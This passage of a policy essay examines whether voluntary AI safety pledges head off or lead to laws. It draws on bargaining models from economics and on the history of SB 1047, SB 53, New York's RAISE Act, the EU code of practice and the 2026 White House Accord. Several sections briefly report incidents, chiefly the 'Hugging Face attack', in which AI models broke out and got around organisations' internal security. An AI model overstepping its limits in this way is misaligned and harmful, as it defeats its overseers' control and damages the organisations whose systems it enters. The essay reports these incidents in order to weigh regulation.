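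Legal risk may have encouraged Anthropic and OpenAI to weaken their pledges, but both had good reasons to do so without it. Anthropic dropped its pause clause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which seems to fit the legal explanation. But it blamed competition, and the policy it weakened was not the main document it had written to satisfy the law, because it had published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. OpenAI made its exception for careless rivals in April 2025, five months before California passed SB 53.

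Other parts of the frameworks have become more demanding. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control, which the company's voluntary framework leaves out. The Governance Framework's four risk categories match the four risks that signers of the European Union's 2025 code of practice must assess, so regulators, not OpenAI, probably chose them. Legal deadlines may also have prompted Meta's more detailed framework.

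On this evidence, the objection is right about promises that the law leaves to the company, such as when to pause, though companies have been weakening those anyway. The objection is mostly wrong about subjects that regulators require companies to cover, because companies can't avoid those by saying nothing. Legislators can reduce the problem by setting a minimum for each framework, including a list of risks, a deadline for each assessment and a duty to publish the result. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

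The more serious risk may be that companies stop speaking openly about danger. The nonprofits suing to freeze AI development have used executives' warnings as evidence against their companies, and a company that had kept quiet would have given them less to quote. But securities law presses companies that are going public to disclose such dangers. In its November filing for a share offering, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover, and the nonprofits promptly quoted that warning too.

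A company that keeps two frameworks can advertise the ambitious one and tell a court that only the modest one is binding. Before celebrating a new promise, a campaign should therefore ask the company to put it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. A refusal would suggest that the company does not want to be legally bound by the promise.

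## Moving from pledges to laws

A company may make a pledge to head off a law, and legislators may later write that pledge into law. Economists studying pollution in the 1990s worked out when companies are likely to use pledges to head off laws. There is now some evidence from AI on both practices.

### What a company will give to avoid a law

Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 30% chance of passing. The company's expected loss from the law is $30 million, so it will accept a voluntary measure costing up to that amount if the measure would prevent the law. If the law has only a 5% chance of passing, the company will spend no more than $5 million, so it will pledge less.

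*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) builds this reasoning into a model of a polluter bargaining with a regulator. The regulator has a limit too, because accepting a pledge means giving up a 30% chance of the full law. It should refuse any pledge that delivers less than 30% of the law's protection.

There is usually room for a deal between these limits. Segerson and Miceli (1997) pointed out in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* that a voluntary measure can be cheaper than a law because the company has more freedom in how it meets the goal. The first safety measures also tend to be the cheapest. Suppose the cost rises with the square of the protection, so that half of the law's protection costs a quarter as much as all of it. If the company would spend up to 30% of what the law would cost it, it would then provide up to √0.3, or about 55%, of the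 law's protection.

| Chance of the law | Least protection the regulator should accept | Most the company will give |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 22% |
| 30% | 30% | 55% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% |

Where they end up within the range depends on who bargains better. A pledge can therefore be a good deal for the public, even though it delivers less than the law would have.

The model is too favorable to AI pledges because it assumes that the company keeps its promise and that whoever accepts the promise can call off the law. A White House that likes a pledge can't stop California, New York and Brussels from legislating. If the pledge only cuts the chance of a law from 30% to 20%, it saves the company an expected $10 million, and the company won't spend more than that on it. The threat of a law can also fade after the company signs. If the chance drops to 5%, a promise that costs $30 million may no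 longer seem worth keeping, unless breaking it would make the law likely again.

When many companies are involved, each is also tempted to let others make the sacrifice. Dawson and Segerson (2000) found in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* that some firms will still join an agreement to avoid a tax, even though the rest benefit without joining. Free-riding matters less among the leading American AI developers, since nearly all of them sign the main pledges.

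### Making a law not worth the fight

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that organising a campaign for a law is expensive, so a company can offer just enough to make the campaign not worth the trouble.

Suppose a law would be worth 15 to a group of advocates, and winning it would take money and effort worth 10. They would gain 5, so they campaign for it. If the companies first volunteer something worth 6 to the advocates, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would take, so the advocates don't campaign. They gain 6 instead of 5, and the companies avoid the law. Maxwell and his coauthors set out conditions under which everyone gains this way.

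If the advocates already have allies, staff and a draft bill, pushing for a law might lower their payoff by only 4. The companies would then have to offer a pledge worth more than 11 to dissuade them. So a coalition that is ready to legislate can win a better pledge even if its bill never passes.

Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where membership of conservation groups rose. The economists used this rise in membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, but it is imperfect because people who join conservation groups may also boycott companies or complain to local officials.

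The sums also leave out people who take no part in the fight, though a danger from AI could reach people everywhere. They are also only as good as the advocates' estimate of what the pledge is worth. If a pledge seems to be worth 6 but the company delivers only 1, the advocates have given up their law for much less than they expected.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models how a company and activists behave when a regulator might act. In the model, the company regulates itself to prevent a law, while activists start boycotts and keep them going to make a law more likely. By this logic, a group that agrees to stop campaigning in return for a pledge also gives up a way to press for a law.

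### Whether a pledge weakens support for a law

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested part of this with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. The experiments showed each group companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much government regulation the group still wanted.

Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, even activists and officials, who should be the hardest to satisfy. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

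For campaigners, a pledge that every developer signs does the most to ease developers' fears of falling behind a rival, but it may also do the most to reduce demand for a law. The White House Accord of September 2026 carries this risk because the leading American developers all signed it.

The experiments measured what people wanted after learning about a programme, so they can't show whether the effect would survive a broken promise or an accident like the Hugging Face attack. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) also sets out the opposite possibility, that corporate action on something like cage-free eggs leads people to think the issue needs a law. The history of American egg laws is at least compatible with this, since most of the states that now restrict cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens acted after the big wave of company pledges began in 2015. But the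 same animal welfare groups campaigned for both the pledges and the laws, so the laws might have come anyway.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The best evidence that AI pledges can lead to laws comes from California, where it took two attempts to enact one. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

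Wiener argued that the bill mostly required companies to do the safety testing they had already promised. Google, Meta and OpenAI had all signed the White House pledges of 2023, but all three opposed the bill. OpenAI said the federal government, not the states, should regulate these risks. Anthropic got some of the changes it wanted and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

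The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts to advise him. Their June 2025 report recommended more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

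Wiener rewrote SB 53, a narrower bill, around these ideas, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The new law dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on dangerous releases. It instead requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

The act explicitly builds on the pledges. In the act's findings, the legislature wrote that major developers had already made such frameworks the industry's best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. A legislator could now defend the duty as something responsible companies already did. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

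OpenAI tried to use voluntary promises in the opposite way in August 2025, when it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Signing would then have substituted for following the state's law, much as the bargaining model predicts.

### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul's negotiators rewrote it to resemble SB 53 and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53's.

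The EU passed a law first and then asked companies to sign a code of practice for following it. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, but gives few details on how. Independent experts supplied those details in the code, finished in July 2025. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

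The code's safety chapter is a stricter version of the companies' own if-then frameworks. It has a kind of pause clause, under which signers promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. Companies still set the criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to explain them to a regulator.

| | Before release | Outside check | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yearly audit | 72 hours |
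| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a report on the model and follow the company's own framework | None required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, final text (expected to take effect in 2027) | Publish and follow a framework | None required | 72 hours |
| EU code (2025) | No release unless the company judges the risks acceptable | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
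| Warner's bill (blocked in September 2026) | Safety plan; give a federal board access 45 days ahead | The board | 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

The pledges seem to have shaped what these laws say more than whether they exist. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the first safety framework, and in California, Wiener was pushing for a law whether or not companies supported it. But the frameworks gave legislators a model to copy, and Newsom signed the bill that did so after rejecting one that went further. California began requiring such frameworks by law two years and three months after the first one appeared, which is quick for legislation but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

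### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

SB 53 failed its first big test because it did not cover the Hugging Face attack or the similar breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major developer to ask for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, make developers monitor them for serious incidents, and require better protection against models that get around a company's internal security.

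OpenAI's request defined incidents as conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, so a model that wrecked a hospital's scheduling system without exposing any secrets might not count. The request came ten days before the end of California's legislative session, which left legislators almost no time to act on it that year. A company facing lawsuits over an accident also has an obvious reason to look helpful.

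Even so, the request is good evidence for the stepping-stone view. The accident created the pressure, but SB 53 made it more practical to act on, because amending a definition is much easier than writing a new law. The request also suggests that a company may object less once a law exists and its rivals have to obey it too.

### 29 September 2026

People who argue that pledges replace laws often cite the events of 29 September 2026. That day, the leading American developers signed the White House Accord, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would have made some of the same safeguards compulsory.

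In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to give their model weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026). He told reporters that the country could not rely on "the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The government already had a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, under an executive order, but in August Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that its standards were opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

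His September bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the usual vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, that he would rather have a role for "independent judges", and that any federal standard must also deal with the patchwork of state laws.

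None of these reasons depends on the Accord, and the timing makes it an unlikely cause. Warner had planned to make his request on 24 September, five days before the signing, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*. Cruz was negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and those talks were in trouble well before the executives reached the White House:

- On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go.
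- On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation.
- On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance of a law before the midterm elections had essentially gone.
- Before dawn on the 29th, Everett and Gold reported that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated by this.

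So the coincidence doesn't prove that the Accord caused Warner's bill to fail. The bill had no number and any one senator could block it, so it would almost certainly have failed even without the Accord. The objection also doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

Politicians used the Accord that day to explain why they were not legislating. When reporters asked House Speaker Mike Johnson about regulation, he praised the companies' principles and promised only that Congress would keep deliberating. Trump, asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, said, "Because they're outstanding people." Neither man had wanted a law beforehand, so the Accord didn't change their minds, but it gave them a better answer to questions about regulation.

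Economists had usually assumed that governments and companies agree on voluntary measures to prevent a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) showed that governments can also turn to such agreements as a weaker tool when political opposition has already made a stronger one impossible. This explanation fits the evidence better than a plot to defeat one bill, and it implies that the Accord came about because there was no law.

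Others at the Capitol treated the Accord as a beginning. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, thought the industry could work out rules it could accept and perhaps a form of certification. The Accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". But Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would restrain themselves.

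Congress stayed interested in a law after that day, which suggests that the Accord had not satisfied it. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported Warner's promise to keep pushing for the bill. By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, two of them the strongest so far, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release.

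None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although the June draft of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have frozen state laws. The Accord evidently didn't stop legislators from asking for more, but proposing a bill is easy, and none of these has passed.

The Accord also became firmer as the political threat grew. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that by 2 October the industry was preparing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. In December, after the Democrats had done well in the midterms, the signers accepted the Accord's first deadlines. Segerson and Miceli's model would predict this, but other AI incidents in the autumn may have mattered just as much.

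### The dispute over small steps

Advocates who agree that pledges should become laws still disagree about which laws to ask for. Some would accept a reporting law now and build on it. Others think small laws waste the little attention politicians give to AI.

Supporters of small steps can point to New York, which copied California within three months, and to OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53. They can also note that The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 only because the law had made OpenAI write down its rules. Regulators who receive incident reports for two years will also know much more about what to require next.

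Critics can argue that legislation weakened between 2024 and 2026. SB 1047 could have stopped a release, but SB 53 and the final RAISE Act can't. SB 53 also didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its pause clause. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that reducing the danger requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers towards unsafe decisions. Requiring developers to publish a document does little to bring about those changes.

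A rough calculation helps locate the disagreement. Suppose a strict law is worth 100 and has a 30% chance of passing, while a reporting law is worth 10 and can pass now. Holding out for the strict law is worth 30 on average. Passing the reporting law first is worth 10 plus the strict law's expected value after that. If the strict law's chance stays at 30%, the total is 40. If it rises to 45% because advocates gained allies while passing the reporting law, the total is 55. Passing the reporting law first does net harm only if it lowers the strict law's chance below 20%.

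Nobody has measured whether passing a small law reduces demand for stronger ones. Experiments by Malhotra and his coauthors suggest it could, since modest measures by companies made people want less regulation, but the experiments didn't test laws. AI bills in Congress have become stronger since California and New York passed their laws. The Hugging Face attack probably explains most of that change, so the change is weak evidence that small laws help, but it does count against the idea that they prevent further legislation.

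The critics have a stronger argument about time. If dangerous models are a year or two away, a law that takes two years to pass and another two to amend may come too late. A campaign that believes this has good reason to ask for the strict law first, even if it is unlikely to pass. A strict bill can also lead to a better pledge while it is pending. A company that faces a 30% chance of a law costing it $100 million will spend up to $30 million to avoid it, but only up to $8 million to avoid an 80% chance of a reporting law costing $10 million.

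Opponents of regulation think both camps are moving too early. They argue that rules written before anyone understands the harm will burden useful work and miss the real danger. They have a good example in SB 53. Legislators defined a loss of control in terms of deaths and injuries, but the first major incident was a burglary. Opponents can also cite Europe's privacy law, the GDPR. The economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues estimated that it drove about a third of the apps from Google's store and halved the number of new ones.

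The comparison with the GDPR is weaker than it looks, because the GDPR applied to small app makers as well as large companies, while SB 53's main duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million, which can easily afford to write a report. Frontier developers have kept releasing new models quickly since January 2026, but this shows only that a light law does little damage. It wouldn't reassure anyone about a licensing system that could delay every release. The gap in SB 53 is also easier to fix than to avoid, since lawmakers who waited until they fully understood the harm would have had no law to amend in August.

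A campaign can reduce the risk that its pledge replaces a law by asking companies both to sign the pledge and to publicly support a bill with the same terms before it goes to a vote. A company that means to keep its promise gains from this, because the bill would bind its rivals too. The Accord's signers have accepted that codifying their commitments may make sense over time, so a campaign could start by asking each of them which bill it supports and by what date.
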